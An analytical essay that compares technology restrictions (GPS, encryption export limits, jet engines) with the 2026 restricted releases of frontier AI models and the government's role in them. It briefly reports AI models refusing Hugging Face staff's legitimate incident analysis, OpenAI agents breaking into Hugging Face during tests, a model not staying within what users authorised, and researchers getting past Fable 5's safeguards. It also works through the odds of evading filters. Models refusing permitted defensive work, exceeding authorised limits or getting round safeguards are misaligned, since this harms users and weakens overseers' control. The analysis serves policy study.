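The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) with public money. Anyone with a receiver could use its civilian signal for free, so other countries could benefit without building anything. But a country that wanted the same precision as the United States without American permission would have needed its own satellites, and at the time only Russia had a comparable system.

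A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, the satellite appears 30 metres nearer or further than it is. The US Defense Department used this sensitivity in a feature called selective availability. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a US government briefing, the department varied the satellites' clock signals and altered the orbital data they broadcast. The variations followed a code, so American forces and other authorised users could remove them. For everyone else, horizontal errors were within about 100 metres 95 per cent of the time. Their measured position wandered at varying speeds, which made it hard to improve by averaging.

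The Defense Department switched the feature on in March 1990 but reduced the error to zero that September, during the build-up to the Gulf War. American forces had too few military receivers, so many soldiers were using civilian ones, and the restriction was hindering the people it was meant to help. The military restored the error after the war.

Civilians found a way around it that needed no knowledge of the code. A fixed station that already knows its exact position can measure the error in each satellite's signal:

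error = measured distance − true distance

Suppose a station is 20,200,000 metres from a satellite, but the signal gives a distance of 20,200,040 metres. The station broadcasts a correction of 40 metres, and a nearby ship subtracts it from its own measurement. This method, called differential GPS, works because receivers in the same region see nearly the same error at the same moment. The station has to update its corrections every few seconds, and they become less accurate with distance.

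By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running such stations along the American coast, which gave ships positions accurate to within 10 metres. The Coast Guard was therefore paying to remove an error that another part of the government had added. A foreign army could have set up its own stations. The error still mainly affected people without a correction service, such as hikers and most drivers.

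President Clinton ended GPS selective availability at midnight on 1 May 2000. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that the 95 per cent error was expected to fall from 100 metres to 12. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the decision as help for civilian and commercial users. Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) reported a more cynical theory, that the decision was meant to help Vice President Al Gore's presidential campaign.

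This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* gives a military reason for ending selective availability. The government had planned to end it by 2006, but could do so six years early because the armed forces had found a way to deny GPS to an enemy in one area without affecting the rest of the world. The source is weak, but its explanation is compatible with the commercial one and plausible, because a military that could block GPS locally had little reason to make it less accurate for everyone. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without selective availability.

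The restriction on GPS accuracy officially lasted ten years, but it stopped limiting users with access to corrections much sooner. The government could easily impose and remove it because it owned every satellite. When the government lifted the restriction at midnight, every civilian receiver in the world became more accurate without any modification. An AI developer can similarly change a hosted model for all its customers at once.

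### Encryption: a limit on the length of keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, largely controlled the field in the United States until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The most advanced methods were secret and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies.

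Secrecy gave the British government a lead of only about four years on a new encryption method. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a practical way for two people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency told nobody outside the intelligence world until 1997, but three researchers at MIT who didn't know the result existed discovered essentially the same method and published it in 1977.

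From then on, university researchers did much of the advanced work in public, and software companies funded their products through sales. To catch up, a follower needed a published paper, an ordinary computer and a competent programmer, none of which was as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. But the US government still treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it.

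In practice, companies in the early 1990s could usually export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, meaning 40 binary digits. An attacker who tries every possible key finds the right one after an average of

2^(n − 1)

attempts, where n is the number of bits. A machine that tries a million keys a second needs about six days to break a 40-bit key. With 56 bits, the length in the American civilian standard of 1977, it would need over 1,100 years. With 128 bits, it would need more than a trillion trillion years. Each extra bit doubles the work for the attacker but costs the user almost nothing, so a small change in the permitted length made an enormous difference.

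The limit suited the NSA because it could break 40-bit keys, but soon others could too. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost it less than $250,000. Foreign customers who obeyed the American rules were protected against casual snooping but not against criminals with a modest budget.

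Strong encryption had already spread outside the United States. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and people quickly copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. The rules on munitions did not cover books, so anyone could legally carry one abroad, scan the pages and rebuild the software, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version.

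Phil Karn, an engineer, also challenged the distinction between printed and electronic code in court. He had permission to export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and he lost in the lower court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, argued that source code was speech and that the government could not make him get a licence to publish it. He won in the lower court and again on appeal in May 1999. The appeal court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never settled the matter nationally.

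Some cryptographers, including one quoted in *On 40-bit encryption* (Reinhold, 2014), consider the Bernstein ruling the main reason the controls were relaxed. Commercial pressure was probably at least as important. *Encryption Technology* (Congressional Research Service) describes software companies and privacy groups lobbying Congress together, and five committees taking up a bill to loosen the controls while the administration still opposed it. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could see that the controls were losing them business without preventing anyone from buying strong encryption.

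The government relaxed its export controls in steps. For a time it allowed 56-bit exports from companies that promised to build in "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain a user's key. In 1998 it backed away from this requirement and eased exports of stronger products to American companies' subsidiaries, insurers and some other customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, and the rules followed in January 2000. In *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review*, Schneier (1999) expected this to allow nearly free export of almost any product. He warned that the plan did not cover research, so the court cases still mattered.

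The controls probably did have a limited effect. Companies found it inconvenient to maintain two versions of a product, and most people never change their settings, so a lot of software outside the United States used weak encryption for years. This made it easier to listen in on ordinary people, but it did little against criminals or foreign agencies that installed PGP.

### The weak version outlived the rule

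In March 2015, fifteen years after the relaxation, researchers announced FREAK, an attack on modern users that exploited weak encryption left over from the old export limits. In the 1990s, web servers had needed a weak mode so that exported browsers could connect to them. This mode limited one type of key to 512 bits, and keys of this type have to be much longer than those in the earlier examples to be equally secure. Many servers still had the mode in 2015, although hardly anyone knew this or needed it.

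An attacker between a browser and a server could intercept the browser's request for a strong connection and ask for the export version instead. The server would reply with a 512-bit key. Several browsers, including Apple's Safari, had a flaw that made them accept this key even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could work out the secret part of the key in about seven hours on rented computers for roughly $100, then read and alter the traffic. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack. In May another team announced Logjam, which exploited the 512-bit limit in a different method for agreeing on keys.

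A rule intended to weaken foreigners' security also left American websites and users vulnerable. The deliberate error in GPS signals left no lasting weakness, because one owner controlled all the satellites and switched it off. Nobody could withdraw the weak encryption code, which thousands of organisations had copied into their own systems.

### Jet engines and knowledge that nobody writes down

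Countries that trailed in military jet engines stayed behind even though they could buy, examine and sometimes steal them. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, while China has struggled to match American fighters. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and can't fully record in drawings. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* notes that the countries that make engines built up their expertise over decades. Small defects also matter. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) calls a 0.1 per cent chance of failure unacceptable for a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance per flight, a fleet that flew 10,000 times a year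 would have about ten engine failures. AI developers also rely on tacit knowledge to train large models, but people who only copy or use a model don't need it.

### Conditions under which restriction lasted

A handful of cases can't show how much each condition mattered, because the conditions tended to occur together. Nuclear weapons had nearly all of them and encryption had almost none. The judgements about AI in the table are therefore rough.

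The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is governments' motive for acquiring them. Most governments agreed to go without nuclear weapons with little harm to their economies, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them help with civil nuclear power in return. Nearly a quarter of American businesses already use AI, and governments that agreed to go without the best models would be giving up something their own companies want. The same model may also help both researchers and attackers.

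Advanced chips look more like enriched uranium, since very few companies can make them. But unlike the uranium in a bomb, which is used up, chips can be reused to train and run many models. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability has fallen every year. Inspectors would find a frontier training cluster much more easily than a small centrifuge plant, but they might not notice a follower who reached the same capability two years later with a hundredth of the equipment.

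| Condition | Where it helped restriction last | Where it was missing or disappeared | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers control an essential input | Enriched uranium before centrifuges spread; GPS satellites | Encryption | Met for the most advanced chips |
| Nobody can cheaply copy the finished product | Nuclear weapons; jet engines | Encryption | Not met once someone publishes or steals the weights |
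| Most of those able to acquire the capability choose not to | Nuclear weapons | GPS; encryption | Not met |
| No supplier outside the controls offers an adequate substitute | Nuclear weapons, apart from leaks such as Khan's | GPS once corrections were available; encryption | Not met for abilities that open-weight models already have |
| The frontier can advance without sales to those shut out | Nuclear weapons; GPS | Commercial encryption | Disputed: losing one market may cost little, but losing most customers would cost a great deal |
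| Others can detect an attempt in time to act | Large diffusion plants | Small centrifuge plants; encryption | Disputed: large clusters are visible, but later and smaller training runs may not be |
| Followers need tacit knowledge as well as plans | Nuclear weapons; jet engines | Encryption | Disputed for building models; not met for running them |

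## Restricting who may use the most capable models

Anthropic and OpenAI control their hosted models much as the Defense Department controlled GPS. In 2026 they used that control to limit some capabilities to a small group of users, and from June the US government increasingly told them how to use it.

### How a restricted release works

An organisation that wants access first tells the developer who it is and what it plans to do. If the developer approves, the organisation gets an account. Every request from that account goes to the developer's servers, where a classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous requests, checks it. The developer can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, or answer it and keep a record. The developer also looks for patterns across requests, because a single step of an attack often looks harmless, and can close an account it thinks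 someone is misusing.

Approved users often face fewer refusals than the public does. A bank testing its own network for weaknesses sends much the same requests as a thief, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief makes the model nearly useless for the bank's tests. Anthropic therefore gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

Vetting also makes up for a weakness of filters. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who rewords a request n times gets at least one version through with probability

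1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but someone with 100 fake accounts can raise it above 99 per cent. This is a realistic worry, because the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described used tens of thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make each new fake account harder to open.

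Filters also block many harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 990 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly ten out of eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Another reason to vet customers is that a developer can loosen the filter for those it knows.

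### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI tried an early form of restriction in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It feared that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version at first and released larger ones in stages until November. OpenAI could not reverse any of these releases because it was giving away the weights. In practice the restriction lasted six months, because in August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model.

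In 2020, OpenAI sold hosted access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, later named this approach "structured access" and presented it as an alternative to either publishing a model or hiding it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave structured access to organisations the company chose, and OpenAI ran a similar group called Daybreak. Independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks Anthropic had described, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The US government also began to take an interest in who had access.

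### The June order

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony because of worries about American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directed the NSA to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a secret test of its hacking ability. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for such models. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory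 licensing.

The 30 days come before the restricted release, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with trusted partners. OpenAI said that week that it would comply, as reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully have required permits without an existing or new statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* gave more weight to the secret test that the order told agencies to build, because a compulsory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

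### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand to look for security flaws, and that officials had not objected to the planned release. Amazon researchers then found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse.

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including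 Americans.

The White House and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and that defenders routinely did such work. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell which side was right.

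Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved organisations in the United States.

The Atlantic Council considers export controls a poor tool for restricting who may use a model. Export controls normally target a particular use, such as building a weapon, while this order covered an entire service and class of users. But the order took effect within hours, because both models were on servers that Anthropic controlled.

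### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned to sell its next models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to the general public. At the government's request, it instead released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. The government was therefore already influencing releases before it had written its framework, which was not due until August.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. According to The Decoder, the request came out of talks with two White House offices, but Lutnick then called to warn the company not to proceed until more agencies had agreed. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved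 a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

In mid-July CNBC reported that the government was now also deciding which companies could join Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects this to a government programme called Gold Eagle. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo and with Lutnick's condition that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. It is less certain how far the government controls the rest of the lists.

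### GPT-6 Astra and a framework nobody outside has read

OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The company restricted access to some of the model's functions instead of the whole model. Customers could buy Astra for ordinary work, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Most customers lose very little this way, but the public model still has the hacking ability, so the restriction depends on the filters working.

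The government's framework was final by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the rules but open-source developers mostly had not. Small developers will struggle to prepare for a review if they don't know its criteria.

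CAISI, the civilian body that tests models, has become less open. It has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked it to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Some critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It now has a budget of $10 million, no permanent leader and a longer name that refers to "Super Intelligence".

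OpenAI itself has so far imposed most of the restrictions on GPT-6's successors. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

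The six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how companies control their own systems and don't determine who may use them.

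A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, one of several such proposals in Congress, would require the NSA to review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

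Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a narrower bill. The government could block a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the summer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it had just gone through a shutdown with no judge involved, though the design may still be sound.

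### How long each ability stayed exclusive

The table shows how long approved users had an ability before others could get something comparable. Each period starts with the first restricted use outside the developer, so it excludes internal testing. An asterisk marks a comparison based only on a general index.

| Restricted ability | First restricted use (2026) | First comparable public model | First comparable open-weight model | Months of exclusivity |
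|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: writing exploits | 7 April | Fable 5, 9 June, with cyber safeguards | GLM-5.3, late August | 2 until the safeguarded model; nearly 5 until open weights |
| Mythos 5: finding flaws | 9 June | Fable 5, 9 June, with cyber safeguards | GLM-5.3, late August, on Z.ai's own figures | None until the safeguarded model; about 2.5 until open weights |
| Mythos 5: writing exploits | 9 June | Fable 5, 9 June, with cyber safeguards | None known by early December | Nearly 6 so far |
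| GPT-5.6: general work | 26 June | GPT-5.6 itself, 9 July | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November* | Under half a month until public sale; up to 4.3 until open weights |
| GPT-6 Astra: full cyber functions | September | None known without the safeguards | None known by early December | About 3 so far |

The entry for GPT-5.6 follows from Raschka's index. No closed model scored as high on it as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have passed GPT-5.6, which came out before Fable 5.1. But the index doesn't test hacking, and an earlier open model may already have passed GPT-5.6.

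The first row is better supported because Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same task, but the real period may have been shorter. AISI grouped OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview as a large jump in hacking ability, and Anthropic argued in June that other models on sale could do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Neither claim shows that an ordinary customer could get a public model to write attacks as well as Mythos Preview did.

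Whether Fable 5 ended Mythos Preview's exclusivity depends on the safeguards. Customers who obeyed the rules still could not use the hacking ability, but someone who knew the Amazon researchers' method may have gained access to it in June.

For three of the five abilities, exclusive access ended when another company released an open-weight model, or had ended by then at the latest. Anthropic could decide when to sell Fable 5, and the government could make OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 by 13 days, but neither had any say over when Z.ai or Moonshot would publish a model.

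### Holding back findings instead of models

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced the separate problem of what to do when a model discovers something dangerous. Anthropic had published such results openly that summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from 28 July, describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview. The first seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The second improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, which scrambles data in fewer rounds than real systems use. Neither attack affected any system in use. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, noted that the model was still unreleased, so the public had the findings but not the tool that produced them.

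The company was more careful with its next results, which concerned lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions anyone can see which grid point is closest to a given spot, but in hundreds of dimensions no known method finds it in a reasonable time. Designers base encryption on that difficulty, and they expect this encryption to survive quantum computers, which could break most of today's methods. The US government published lattice-based standards in 2024. To keep keys small, the standards use lattices with extra internal structure, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

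Anthropic's unreleased models found a method that in theory solves some of the underlying problems. The company disclosed it in November at an invitation-only meeting of cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, and shared it with the US government. News leaked over a holiday weekend. On 30 November the company published four papers, which a new group of leading cryptographers had reviewed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026).

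The group concluded that the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards. The method would require a quantum computer that does not exist. Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the result into a practical attack, but that its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reported an objection from Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, that a result with no immediate consequences gave "little reason to keep it secret for so long". The secrecy led researchers to spend weeks speculating that AI had broken RSA, which protects email and many company networks. But Anthropic could know the result was harmless only after testing whether it could be extended. If it could have been, early publication would have been a serious mistake. A few weeks of checking seems reasonable,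 and a short public statement that no system in use was at risk might have prevented most of the rumours.

OpenAI reportedly went further and restricted its own research. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. He warned that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026) describes the policy as limiting the work to a need-to-know basis rather than halting it completely. OpenAI had not confirmed the policy.

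Withholding a finding differs from withholding a model. A developer can withdraw hosted access to a model, but it can't take back knowledge of a mathematical weakness once it has told somebody. A finding may also fit on a few pages and need no special hardware. Most importantly, defenders can often fix a software flaw with an update, while replacing an encryption standard takes years. The developer can't tell all the thousands of organisations that need to start replacing it without also alerting attackers.

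Avoiding the research does not solve this problem either, because another company or government may find the same weakness and keep it secret, as Britain's signals intelligence agency did with its encryption method in the 1970s. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to the new encryption faster, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Defenders could act on that warning without knowing any details of an attack.

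### Should governments choose the customers?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has the power of a licensing authority without a law to limit it. In its hypothetical example, an administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold up one company's model while letting a rival his family had invested in release its own. The fear of retaliation is plausible, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk months before the shutdown, after a dispute over military and surveillance uses.

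Critics on the right make the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the June order that voluntary testing would become compulsory approval, and treats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. But the Fable 5 directive rested on export law that predated the order. Companies comply with the voluntary process partly because the government has shown that it will use other powers if they don't.

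Defenders of government involvement can reply that someone has to choose who gets access. Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI picked the partners themselves and often chose major customers, and voters couldn't remove them for choosing badly. A government may also know things about an applicant or a threat that a company doesn't. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

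The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders require public criteria and a written finding of broad, continuing harm, which would have to reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The orders would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. That limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would probably have mattered more, because the government would have had to state what it thought the Amazon researchers had shown.

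### Safeguards that fail

The Amazon researchers' discovery also gives reason to doubt that a filter makes a model with a dangerous ability safe to sell. A method that gets past the filter can spread quickly, and a developer that blocks one wording may miss the next. On this view, restricting the unfiltered version achieves little, because people can reach the same ability by getting past the public model's weakest filter.

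Safeguards are easier to repair on a hosted model than on one whose weights have been published, because the developer can study how a filter was bypassed, change the classifier and apply the fix for every user at once. Someone who gets past the filter gets answers to some requests but not a copy of the model, and the requests leave a record that may identify them. These advantages help little if one successful attack does most of the damage. Filters are therefore reasonable protection against widespread, moderately harmful misuse but much weaker protection against a rare catastrophe. If an ability could cause a catastrophe, a developer has more reason to keep it out of the public version.

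### Foreign users and Chinese open models

Restricting models by nationality gives foreigners a reason to look for alternatives. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales, and *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) treats the June decisions as a question of AI sovereignty for countries outside the United States. Under the July terms, a German hospital can't use Mythos 5 to search its software for flaws, but it can download GLM-5.3. When The National asked whether the restrictions undermined American alliances on AI, the State Department answered that technological dominance and protecting critical technology "are not mutually exclusive".

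One defence of the restrictions is that they were short-lived. Foreigners can buy Fable 5 again, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for less than two weeks. Most foreign customers want a model for writing or programming and don't need its full hacking ability. But they also care whether the service will be available next month. A 19-day shutdown is about 5 per cent of a year, and a company that would lose $100,000 a day without its model would lose $1.9 million. That company might well pay for a server with a downloaded model as a backup, and it could keep buying from Anthropic as well. The restrictions can therefore spread Chinese models even if American companies lose few customers at first.

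US lawmakers have begun to debate restricting those models as well. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Supporters can argue that agencies shouldn't depend on software from a rival state, since its hidden weaknesses may be hard to find by testing. But some products the government buys may use a Chinese model because it is cheap and runs privately. Their makers would have to switch to a more expensive model or to an American open-weight one, which would probably be weaker.

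The bill would limit adoption inside the US government but would not stop anyone else from downloading the models. A wider ban would bind law-abiding American companies, including those that want to test their own defences, while criminals and foreign users could keep the copies they have. It would also face the same problem of easy copying as the encryption controls.

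## Whom a restriction delays, and whether the time is used

A ban delays the wrong people if it stops a company from testing its defences while criminals keep the copies they have. Commey's model of release policy helps to identify when this happens by dividing the people shut out of a restricted system into groups that find substitutes at different speeds. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary. Ordinary defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often have none of these options and must wait for a model they can legally use.

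### Attackers and defenders catch up at different rates

Each group finds an adequate substitute at random, at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, attackers obtain substitutes at an assumed rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, attackers would have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders a 50 per cent chance. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

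Restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, the attackers' rate is higher. Commey calls this access inversion. The calculation discounts future access by 35 per cent a year. At the baseline rates, the attackers' advantage is worth a little over two months of access today.

Immediate release would raise both groups' chance of having the capability to 100 per cent. After one year, this would be a gain of 50 percentage points for defenders and 39 for attackers. If the capability is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more.

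This argument for release is inadequate because it leaves out opportunists, who would misuse a free, easy-to-use tool but would never steal one. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. Suppose all three groups count equally and find the capability equally useful. After one year, release has added 0.50 units of defence and about 1.39 units of attack, 0.39 from sophisticated attackers and 1 from opportunists. Release would then do more good than harm only if a unit of defence prevented more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a unit of attack causes.

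Attackers may also get more out of the same model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from release, because the capability is five times as useful to them.

Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that restricts a model for a year can still publish it afterwards. Commey counts this irreversibility as a separate drawback of open release. Restriction can do lasting harm too, for example if a government uses its control of a hosted service against its opponents or if thieves break into the provider.

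An incident in July 2026 showed how restriction can hinder defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, during tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions, the models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. We can't tell from one case how often filters block defenders, and Commey doesn't claim that publishing more models would have prevented the attack. Developers could reduce the problem by letting identified emergency responders bypass the filters, or by giving them a vetted model to run themselves.

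A downloadable model doesn't help every defender either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. An intelligence agency can easily afford that, while a small hospital would have to pay a hosting company to run the model and send its data to that company.

### Can defenders finish first?

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a model before attackers could get an equivalent. But these defenders are protected only once they have found the flaws, written the fixes and installed them. If they complete this work at a rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of s, and the early-access window lasts w years, the chance that a defender finishes before either the attackers catch up or the window closes is

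m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The first factor is the defender's chance of winning a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that someone finishes the race before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so m is 2 per year, and the window also lasts six months. If attackers substitute at Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 per year, defenders have a 52 per cent chance of finishing first. If the attackers' rate is 3 per year, an average of four months, the chance falls to 37 per cent. The rates of 2 and 3 and the six-month window are examples, not estimates. Commey assumes that m is 2.5, which would raise the first chance from 52 to 60 per cent.

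Keeping the model restricted for longer does little against fast attackers. At the attackers' rate of 3, even a permanent restriction would raise the defenders' chance of success only from 37 to 40 per cent. If defenders instead worked twice as fast, their chance would rise to 55 per cent with the original six-month window. A developer that expects rivals to catch up within months should therefore probably put more effort into helping its partners patch than into extending their exclusive access.

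### No policy wins everywhere

Commey compares four ways of releasing a model: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access.

Safeguarded open weights are the best policy in 43.6 per cent of the combinations of inputs, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

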